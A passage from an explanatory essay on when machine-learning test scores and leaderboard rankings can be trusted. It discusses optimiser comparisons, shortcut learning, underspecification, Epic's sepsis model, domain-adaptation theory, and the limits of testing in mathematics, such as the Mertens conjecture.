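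His other concern is that language-model leaderboards often combine many tasks into one ranking, which can make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weak models enter. They finish last on the two tasks A won, but place between B and A on the third. A's rank on that task drops from second to fourth, raising its average to 2, while B stays at 1.67 and takes the lead, even though neither A nor B has changed.

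### The benchmark lottery

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of competitors. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that a method often needs luck to be recognised as the best, because it has to suit the tasks that the community happens to have adopted. They compared the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. Ranking the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different top threes.

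Dehghani and colleagues found the same pattern in the Long Range Arena, which compares network designs on long inputs. When they ranked the designs separately on five of its tasks, at least four different designs came first on a task, and the overall leader came first on none. They also compared the ranking of 32 models on each of the 19 vision tasks in VTAB with the overall ranking. The average Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was about 0.60, so about one pair in five was reversed. On a few tasks the correlation was negative, meaning that most pairs were reversed.

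The SuperGLUE result is less damaging than it sounds. Only six of some 55 models ever came first, so a researcher using any four of the tasks would have picked one of a few good models. Many of the 55 were also variants of the same design, with small differences in score that a change of tasks could easily reverse. The negative correlations on VTAB are harder to explain by near-ties, and suggest that some tasks reward different strengths.

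The formula for combining task scores adds another element of chance. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-fficiency, which scores AI agents on how much they speed up existing programs. Under the benchmark's scoring rule, a few tasks with little speedup can largely determine an agent's score, so one agent may rank below another because of a handful of severe failures.

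### AdamW and its rivals

A lead can also disappear on the same task if the original comparison treated the methods unequally. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of 107 surveys of machine-learning evaluation, Liao, Taori and colleagues found this problem in several subfields. In recommender systems, for instance, a carefully tuned version of matrix factorization, an old technique, outperformed all the newer methods that had supposedly replaced it.

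Optimisers have produced the most thorough recent debate of this kind. Training adjusts a network's connection strengths, or parameters, in many small steps. Each step starts from the gradient, which describes how the model's error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and the optimiser turns the gradient into an update. The standard choice for language models has long been AdamW, which at every step changes each parameter $w$ by

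$$\Delta w = -\eta\left(\frac{m}{\epsilon+\sqrt{v}} + \lambda w\right).$$

Here $m$ is a running average of recent gradients and $v$ is a running average of their squares, so a parameter with consistently large gradients doesn't get disproportionately large steps. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the overall step size, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term, called weight decay, pulls every parameter towards zero.

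Muon, a newer rival, treats each layer's parameters as one matrix. It also averages recent gradients, then factors the average as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ gives the size of the update in each of several independent directions. Muon discards $\Sigma$ and uses approximately $UV^\top$, which makes the update the same size in all of them.

Papers on new optimisers have typically claimed that the new method trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested AdamW and ten rivals on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They suspected that earlier papers had compared well-tuned new methods with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied training recipe, they made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate.

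They therefore tuned every optimiser the same way. Starting from reasonable settings, they varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it clearly reduced the model's loss (its error in predicting text), and repeated this until no change helped. For the larger models, they retuned only the settings whose best value changed with size, and at 1.2 billion parameters they extrapolated those values instead. To measure an optimiser's speed, they divided the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss by the amount that optimiser had used.

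No rival to AdamW was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best, including the matrix-based methods Muon and Soap, were about 1.3 times as fast on the smaller models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the speed gain no longer led to better performance on ten standard language tests, where the AdamW model averaged 67.15% and the Muon model 66.98%.

The ranking of the methods also changed between experiments. Muon led when the training text was one to four times the usual amount for a model's size, but Soap overtook it when there was more. Loss curves sometimes crossed late in training, so a comparison made halfway through could give the wrong ranking. A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues found that two other methods beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because that study's main experiments processed much less text per update, which favours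 methods that smooth out noisy gradients.

Wen and colleagues predicted from the shrinking gains that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, July 2026) casts doubt on this, reporting that Muon and Soap consistently beat AdamW on models with up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers, at the chip company Nvidia, processed up to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) per update, and AdamW performed poorly with batches that large. They carried learning rates over from one optimiser to another using a rule that equalises the typical size of an update, which is less thorough than tuning each optimiser separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists several large Chinese models trained with Muon, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, which suggests that their makers expected a gain but doesn't show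 whether they got one.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (June 2026) suggests that the shrinking gains were partly a result of how researchers were using Muon. Wen, Dang and colleagues replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that fixes the overall size of each parameter matrix and of each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. The improvement did not carry over to a public optimiser benchmark, where Muon needed the same 3,325 steps with Hyperball as without it to reach almost the same loss. Muon with Hyperball also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so that result deserves less weight.

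All these speedups are measured in the amount of training text used. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW on data, training time and tuning effort, using two small language models and two small vision models, with five matched pairs of runs for each. Given equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. Given equal time on one graphics processor, Muon still did better on vision, but AdamW did better on language. Muon's updates took up 56–70% of its training time, compared with 6–9% for AdamW, and its advantage on language was too small to make up for that.

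Muon also suffered more from a lack of tuning. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimiser. Picking one at random would have left Muon on average 13.7% worse than its best result, and AdamW 7.5% worse. With five tries, the gaps fell to 1.7% and 0.4%. The time penalty comes from tiny models and unoptimised code, and they do not expect it to predict how the optimisers would rank on large systems.

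Even the training loss may be the wrong thing to compare, because developers normally fine-tune a language model, or train it further on a narrower task, after its main training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models of 30 to 600 million parameters. The models trained with Muon always had the lower loss before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the AdamW models offered the better combination of learning the new task and remembering the old material, provided that the original training had used enough text. For one mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest models but at only 10 in the largest. Developers usually train on about 20, which is already past the crossover for a 600-million-parameter model.

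### One set of sales data, two rankings

In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) reversed a method's ranking without changing the methods or the data. They compared ways of predicting monthly sales at their employer, Field Nation, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians. The company's own method takes the figure for the same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum. In forecasts of total sales, it came second of 19, and no other method beat it by a statistically significant margin. In forecasts for each of 1,887 customers, it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods beat it significantly.

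The two comparisons differed in a few other ways, so Islam and Mohammed repeated them with the same 19 methods and the same starting dates. The company's method still came second on the total and 17th per customer. Large customers count for more in the total, but giving them more weight in the per-customer ranking moved the method only from 23rd to 20th.

The reason is that individual ups and downs cancel out in a total. In a typical month, total sales differed from their average by 7%, while the median customer's differed by 32%. Almost any reasonable method can follow the smooth total, and the differences between methods show only on the irregular series. Islam and Mohammed also sorted the customers into groups by size and forecast each group's sales:

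| Number of groups | Customers per group | Rank of the company's method (of 19) | Groups with smooth sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 57% |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 51% |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 50% |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 27% |

Most of the fall came with the first split, when each group still had more than a thousand customers. The result isn't specific to one company, since the same kind of method also came first on the total and last on individual series in M5, a public set of retail sales data. The order also changed almost completely when Islam and Mohammed scored the methods on predicting a range of likely values instead of a single figure. For customers who buy only occasionally, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.02. Forecasting further ahead made little difference, as the rankings at six and twelve months had a correlation of 0.98.

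### When the order holds

The size of the lead explains much of the difference between these results. Suppose that new scores follow a line with slope $b$, as they did for ImageNet, and that each model lands randomly above or below it with a standard deviation of $s$ points. Then a lead of $d$ points on the old test reverses on the new one with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{b\,d}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

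where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both models scatter. With ImageNet's slope of 1.11 and, for illustration, a scatter of half a point, a lead of 0.4 points reverses about one time in four, and a lead of two points less than one time in a thousand. The nine designs in the ImageNot study ranged over 28 points on ImageNet. The models that came first and fourth on the original test in Recht and colleagues' study were only 0.4 points apart.

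The rankings at the top of a long-used leaderboard are the least reliable. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models using cleaner labels for ImageNet's test images. The old scores predicted the new ones well among the weaker half of the models, but less well among the best.

A big lead on one test is a weaker guide to a new task that calls for different strengths. *LOVM* (2023) found that the ranking on ImageNet of models that match pictures with text did not capture real changes in ranking from one dataset to another. A varied set of tests gives some protection against this. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) tried to predict how models would rank over 112 time-series datasets by testing them on a few, selected using only features of the data, such as size and shape. With the best selection method, five datasets were enough for a correlation of 0.95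 with the full ranking. For recommender systems, however, careful selection was hardly better than picking datasets at random, so the approach depends on knowing which features of a dataset affect the ranking.

Equal tuning and a shared budget are easier to arrange than a test at full scale, since the evaluator controls both. Wen and colleagues could tune 11 optimisers thoroughly only on small models, and both the size of Muon's lead and the order of its closest rivals changed within the range they tested. A company about to train a model a hundred times larger has to choose an optimiser largely from such experiments.

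## Why do top scorers fail when the data change?

The models that led on ImageNet mostly kept their places when researchers rebuilt or replaced it. Sometimes, though, the best model on the old data ranks last on new data. A hypothetical contest to tell cows from camels shows how this can happen without any mistake in the testing. In 95% of the test photographs, cows appear on grass and camels on sand, and in the other 5% the backgrounds are swapped. One team submits a rule that uses only the background, which scores 95%. Another team's rule uses only the animal's shape and scores 90%, because it goes wrong on blurry or badly angled photographs. The background rule therefore ranks first.

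Now suppose a farm keeps its cows on sand and its camels on grass, and only 5% of its photographs have the usual background. The background rule scores 5% on these photographs, while the shape rule still scores 90%. In general, the background rule's score equals the share of photographs with the usual background, so it beats the shape rule only when that share is above 90%.

The contest met all three conditions for a trustworthy score. A five-point lead on 10,000 test photographs is far too large to be luck, and more photographs from the same source would only confirm the ranking.

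Letting a program use both cues doesn't help. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, the two rules err independently, and the program reads the shape of an animal on grass as a camel's. The animal may be a cow in its usual place whose shape the program misread, with a relative probability of 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, or a camel in an unusual place whose shape it read correctly, with a relative probability of 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. "Cow" is about twice as likely, so the most accurate program follows the background whenever the cues disagree, which gives the same answers as ignoring the shape.

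### Shortcuts

The background in this contest is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects real examples. Networks that recognise cows on grassland misclassify a cow on a beach, and a network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. One pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

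Geirhos and colleagues also built an example simple enough to make the cause of failure clear. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but did no better than guessing once position no longer depended on shape.

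At least three rules solve the original test: one based on shape, one based on position, and one based on the number of white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. As long as the test pictures follow the same pattern as the training pictures, test scores cannot show which rule a network has learned. The network's design can sometimes settle the question. A convolutional network, which detects the same features everywhere in a picture, could not have used position in this way.

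### Equal scores, different models

The shortcut won the cow contest because it scored higher, but with the stars and moons, a network that used shape would have tied with one that used position. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study such ties in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that have equal test scores but behave differently on other data. Which of these models a team gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

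D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test set, the models scored almost the same, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. With that spread, the best and worst of 50 models would typically be about ten points apart. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, so the ordinary scores gave little indication of which models would do best on the pixelated pictures.

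Something similar happened with a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions differed only in the random seed used for the last stage of training. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the versions gave almost equally reliable risk estimates on each of the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new camera.

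The remedy depends on whether a model that uses a shortcut outscores the others or only ties with them. If the models tie, a team can test them on changed data and choose the sturdiest without losing any points on the leaderboard. If the shortcut model scores higher, avoiding the shortcut means accepting a lower score. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the pictures don't show, so the most accurate model for those pictures has to use the ink. But the ink would be missing if a clinic used the model to decide which lesions were suspicious.

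### A logic test that BERT seemed to pass

The correct method for solving a logic problem is beyond dispute, whereas people can always argue about what a photograph classifier should have learned. This makes an experiment on BERT, a language model from 2018, still useful even though the model is long out of date. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) created a family of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists facts and rules and asks whether a statement follows from them. For example, a problem might state that Alice is happy and calm, that anyone happy and calm is kind, and that anyone kind is brave, then ask whether Alice is brave. The answer takes two steps. The problems use between 5 and 30 adjectives, whose meanings don't affect the answer, and need at most six steps.

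A simple procedure, forward chaining, solves every SimpleLogic problem. It applies every rule whose conditions are already satisfied, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues proved by construction that a BERT with $n$ layers has a parameter setting that solves every SimpleLogic problem of up to $n-2$ steps. With this setting, the first layer sorts the text into facts and rules, and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. They also programmed the setting into a standard BERT, and it got every problem right.

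Next they tested whether training would find such a setting. They generated 560,000 problems in each of two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. The "answers first" method decides at random which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in the family. The table shows BERT's accuracy, in percent, by the number of steps a problem needs; random guessing would score 50%.

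| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

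A referee who took test problems from the same source as the training problems would have reported near-perfect reasoning in every case. But forward chaining works equally well no matter how the problems are chosen, so a model that had learned it would not have failed on the other sample. Training on both samples seemed to solve the problem, but when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the "answers first" method, accuracy on the six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

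One cue BERT had learned was the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". In the "rules first" sample, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the training data so that the number of rules mostly stopped predicting the answer, accuracy on six-step "answers first" problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. This is evidence that the cue had been lowering accuracy, but also that it was only one of several.

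Removing them all would take far too much data. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the problems with some cue have the answer "true", where $p$ is more than half. To balance them, one keeps all the "false" problems and an equal number of "true" ones, which is a fraction $2(1-p)$ of the total. To end up with as many problems as before, one therefore has to generate

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. Among problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers were "true", so $k$ is about 5.5. Looking only at those whose facts and rules also had a certain average length raised the share to 97.5% and $k$ to 20. Adding a particular number of rules raised them to 99.1% and about 56. The cost multiplies with each added cue, and nobody has a complete list of the cues.

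### Medical models outside their test sets

The differences between the SimpleLogic samples were known. In practice, a shift can be hidden within a single dataset, and a random split, the usual way of making a test set, will keep it hidden. *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (Efron, 2020) describes a study that measured the activity of 6,033 genes in each of 102 men, 52 of whom had prostate cancer. Efron trained a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees, on half the men and tested it on the other half. With a random split, it misclassified one of the 51 test subjects (2%). In repeated random splits, it never made more than seven mistakes.

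Then Efron trained on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested on those with the highest, keeping the same mix of patients and healthy men. The forest made 12 mistakes, an error rate of 24%. Boosting, another method, went from 4% error to 28%. Efron suspects that the ID numbers follow the order in which the men entered the study and that procedures changed slightly over time, but he could not confirm it. There were many ways to score well on these data. When he deleted all 348 genes that the forest had used, a new forest trained on the remaining genes made no mistakes on a random test half.

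Efron built an artificial dataset to show the mechanism. One subject arrives each day for 400 days, alternately from a treatment group and a control group, and each gene distinguishes the groups only during occasional 30-day episodes. When he split the days at random into training and test sets, the forest's error was 19%, because almost every test day was close to some training days. When he trained it on the first 320 days and tested it on the last 80, the error was about 45%, not much better than guessing. He writes that he would worry about recommending the prostate-cancer rule to a friend.

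In the best-known case of this period, hospitals were already relying on a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, had released the model and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 admissions to their hospital and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model raised alerts for 18% of the admissions and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

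The change of hospital explains only part of this drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded risk scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct for its own definition. The model also used antibiotics as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the model's poor performance. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this input could raise the model's score on Epic's test without giving the doctor useful warning.

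In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined 22 studies of several Epic models, with more than 2.3 million patients in total. They showed that some of the models keep their accuracy in new settings much better than others. These are ordinary statistical models, much simpler than a language model, but hospitals use them every day. Even the original sepsis model was still in use at more than 100 healthcare organisations in August 2025.

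| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (original model) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's own scores did not predict which models would perform as well in outside studies. The end-of-life model had nearly the highest score in the table and lost 0.13, while the deterioration model started much lower and lost almost nothing. The end-of-life model's drop is partly due to a harder task. Two of its three outside studies included only cancer patients, and it is harder to rank seriously ill people by risk than to tell them from healthy ones. In the third study, of more than 200,000 people aged 65 or over, the model scored 0.82,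 which is better but still well below Epic's 0.89.

The averages also hide large differences between hospitals. One study of the original sepsis model at nine hospitals found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Patel and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it.

### What a guarantee would need

It would be useful to know in advance which models will hold up, and learning theory can say what that would take. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how bad a rule's error can get. Let $R(f)$ be the expected error of a rule $f$ on the old distribution and $R'(f)$ its expected error on the new one. Then, for every rule $f$ in the set that a training method can choose from,

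$$R'(f) \le R(f) + D + \lambda.$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two distributions by how often pairs of rules in the set disagree. It is the largest change in any pair's rate of disagreement between old examples and new ones. $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $R(g) + R'(g)$ for any single rule $g$ in the set, so it is small only if some rule does well on both distributions.

The proof takes three steps. Let $g$ be the rule with the smallest sum of errors.

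- If $f$ is wrong on a new example, then either $g$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So $R'(f)$ is at most $R'(g)$ plus the rate at which they disagree on new examples.
- By the definition of $D$, that rate is at most $D$ higher than on old examples.
- On old examples they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most $R(f) + R(g)$.

Adding these up gives the bound.

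In the cow and camel example, suppose the set contains only the background rule and the shape rule. They disagree whenever exactly one is wrong. That happens in 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14% of cases in the original photographs and 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of cases on the farm, so $D$ is 0.72. The shape rule errs 10% of the time in both places, so $\lambda$ is 0.20. The bound for the background rule is therefore 0.05 + 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.97, and its actual error on the farm is 0.95. The bound for the shape rule is 1.02, which is no help because its actual error is only 0.10.

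The farmer could measure $D$ without labels by running both rules on unsorted photographs, and would see that they now disagree six times as often as before. That would be a clear warning, but it would not show which rule to drop. Estimating $\lambda$ requires correct labels for photographs from the farm.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method trained on labeled examples from the old distribution and unlabeled ones from the new can guarantee success with only one of these two conditions, a small $D$ or a small $\lambda$. This holds even under covariate shift, a popular assumption that the same input has the same right answer in both places and only the frequencies differ. The farm satisfies this assumption, because the right answer for a cow on sand is "cow" in both places.

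The argument for a small $D$ uses points spaced evenly along a line. The old examples all lie on odd-numbered points and have the label 0, while the new examples all lie on even-numbered points. The new examples are all labelled 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. The available rules split the line at a single cut-off. Because odd and even points alternate, any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each, so $D$ is tiny. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no point occurs in both distributions.

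A training method receives the same information in the two worlds, so the model it produces cannot depend on which world it is in. Any model gets each new example right in one world and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or more. For any method, however large the sample, there is therefore at least an even chance in one of these worlds that its model will do no better than a coin toss.

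The earlier bound shows that a small $D$ and a small $\lambda$ together are enough, without assuming covariate shift. A follow-up, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, found that the amount of data needed can grow without limit even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related.

These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that failure is common, and the ImageNet replications and Epic's deterioration model show that it often isn't. But no one can guarantee performance on new data without assuming something about how the new distribution relates to the old one. A score on the old test can't confirm that assumption, because the assumption is partly about data the test doesn't contain.

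### Do larger models and broader data solve the problem?

Many of these failures involve small models or narrow training data, which raises the question of whether scale would fix them. In the cow contest, more photographs would help if they came from a wider range of places. A million more from the same pastures would leave the share of usual backgrounds at 95%. If the organiser collected photographs from enough places to lower that share to 80%, the background rule would score 80% and the shape rule would win with 90%.

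D'Amour and colleagues tested the reply on real pictures. Alongside ResNet-50 they used BiT, a much larger network first trained on about 300 million images. They trained its final stage 30 times with different random choices. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between supposedly identical models in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

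| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The averages strongly support the reply. BiT gained about 10 points on ordinary pictures and between 26 and 42 on the changed ones. The spread between models gives mixed support, since it shrank on pixelated pictures but more than doubled on those with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. All 30 BiT models also shared the same first stage of training, so the experiment may understate how much the whole procedure varies. In this experiment, one large increase in scale made failures much less severe without making the models interchangeable. The evidence dates from 2020 and both networks are small by current standards, so it cannot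 show how much of the spread survives in today's models.

Zhang and colleagues had proved that BERT was large enough to solve SimpleLogic problems, so its size was not the obstacle. Broader data helped only with the kinds of problem it included. Geirhos and colleagues expected this to be true generally, because even enormous datasets contain systematic patterns unrelated to the task. BERT's scores don't predict how current language models would do on these problems, because those models are much larger and usually write out their reasoning before answering.

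Changing the method removed most of the failure, with a model of about the same size. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, first repeated the BERT experiment and saw the same pattern of failures. They then trained a similar model, BART, to name just one applicable rule at a time. An ordinary program applied the rule, added the conclusion to the facts, and gave the updated problem back to BART. Accuracy was above 99.8% for every combination of training and test sample. BART did much worse when trained to write out the whole proof by itself, scoring 75.2% when it learned from "rules first" problems and was tested on "answers first" ones. Breaking the task up seems to have helped because the number of rules in a problem doesn't help the model decide which rule to apply next. The model still occasionally invented a rule, such as by writing "courageous" where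 the problem said "fearless".

Epic improved its sepsis model partly by using narrower data. It released a second version in 2022 that each customer can tune on its own past patients, and Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had tuned it this way. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. The improvement can't be attributed to local tuning alone, because Epic had also switched to a more flexible type of model and addressed earlier flaws in its method. The new version also behaved differently across sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise an alert at a risk score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would face many more false alarms with Michigan's.

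## Can a test score stand in for a proof?

A hospital that tests a sepsis model on its own patients learns how the model did on those patients. Tests at other hospitals add more cases, but the total is always finite, whereas a proof also covers cases nobody will ever check. Mathematics allows a direct comparison of testing and proof, because mathematicians have sometimes tested a claim on an enormous number of cases long before anyone settled it by proof.

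### A false conjecture with ten quadrillion cases in its favour

The Mertens function $M(x)$ is the sum of a value assigned to each whole number from 1 to $x$. A number with a repeated prime factor gets 0. Any other number gets +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So 6 = 2 × 3 gets +1, 7 gets −1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gets 0. The number 1 gets +1 because it has zero prime factors, and zero is even. For example, $M(10) = -1$, because 1, 6 and 10 contribute +3 and the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 contribute −4.

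The pluses and minuses nearly cancel. Odlyzko and te Riele, in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*, describe how Franz Mertens published a 50-page table of values up to 10,000 in 1897 and concluded that

$$|M(x)| < \sqrt{x} \quad \text{for all } x > 1$$

was "very probable". Von Sterneck later extended the table to selected values up to five million and proposed a limit half as large for all $x$ above 200. That tighter limit first fails at 7,725,030,629, where $M$ is 43,947 and half the square root is just over 43,946. His table had covered less than a thousandth of the distance.

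Mertens's own limit, $\sqrt{x}$, continued to hold when tested. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, computed $M(x)$ for every whole number up to $10^{16}$, which took about seven and a half months. Apart from some very small numbers, $|M(x)|$ never exceeded $0.571\sqrt{x}$. Hurst (2026), in *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function*, computed the single value $M(10^{25}) = -258{,}560{,}632{,}948$, whose absolute value is about 8% of the square root of $10^{25}$.

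Yet the conjecture is false, as Odlyzko and te Riele had proved in 1985. Their proof uses the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the primes, and its zeros, the points where it equals zero. If the conjecture were true, then apart from a small error,

$$\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{x}} = 2\sum_{\gamma>0} \alpha_\gamma \cos(\gamma \log x - \psi_\gamma),$$

where each zero contributes one wave. The height $\gamma$ of the zero sets the wave's frequency, $\alpha_\gamma$ its size and $\psi_\gamma$ its starting point. The waves mostly cancel, so Odlyzko and te Riele searched for a place where many of the largest ones peak together. They computed the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 digits and used a new algorithm to find one. A theorem based on work by Albert Ingham then shows that if a suitably weighted finite sum of the waves reaches some height anywhere, $M(x)/\sqrt{x}$ gets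 at least arbitrarily close to that height again and again as $x$ grows. They found sums above 1.06 and below −1.009.

This was also a finite computation, but the theorem extended its result to infinitely many values of $x$. It did not identify a specific $x$ that breaks the limit, and nobody has found one since. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, proved that the smallest such $x$ is below about $\exp(1.96 \times 10^{19})$, which has about 8.5 quintillion digits, while Hurst's complete table stops at a 17-digit number.

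Extrapolating from the table did not work well either. Kotnik and van de Lune studied the peaks of $|M(x)|/\sqrt{x}$ and suggested that they grow like $\tfrac12\sqrt{\log\log\log x}$. This formula gives 0.57 at $10^{16}$ and only 0.59 at $10^{25}$, and it puts the first counterexample near $\exp(5.15 \times 10^{23})$. The exponent in Kim and Nguyen's limit is about 26,000 times smaller.

Most experts had stopped believing the conjecture well before 1985, although every computed value agreed with it. Ingham had shown that the conjecture would require infinitely many exact whole-number relations among the heights of the zeros, and nobody could think of a reason for such relations to exist. Here a theoretical argument that fell short of a proof was a better guide than billions of successful tests.

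### Twelve trillion zeros

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the same zeros, has a similar record but remains unproved. It is the conjecture that all of them, apart from some well-understood ones called trivial, have real part 1/2 and so lie on a single line. Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to $3\cdot 10^{12}$*, checked the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 nontrivial zeros, using 7.5 million hours of processor time. They counted how often a version of the zeta function changes sign along the line, since each change marks a zero, and then used a method due to Alan Turing to confirm that the count included every zero up to height $3\cdot 10^{12}$. They also tracked rounding errors to put guaranteed bounds on every computed value.

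Their result is a theorem, because checking every case in a finite range proves the claim for that range. Among other uses, it guarantees the accuracy of a standard estimate of the number of primes below $x$, for every $x$ from 2,657 to about $2 \times 10^{25}$. But it leaves open whether the next zero lies on the line.

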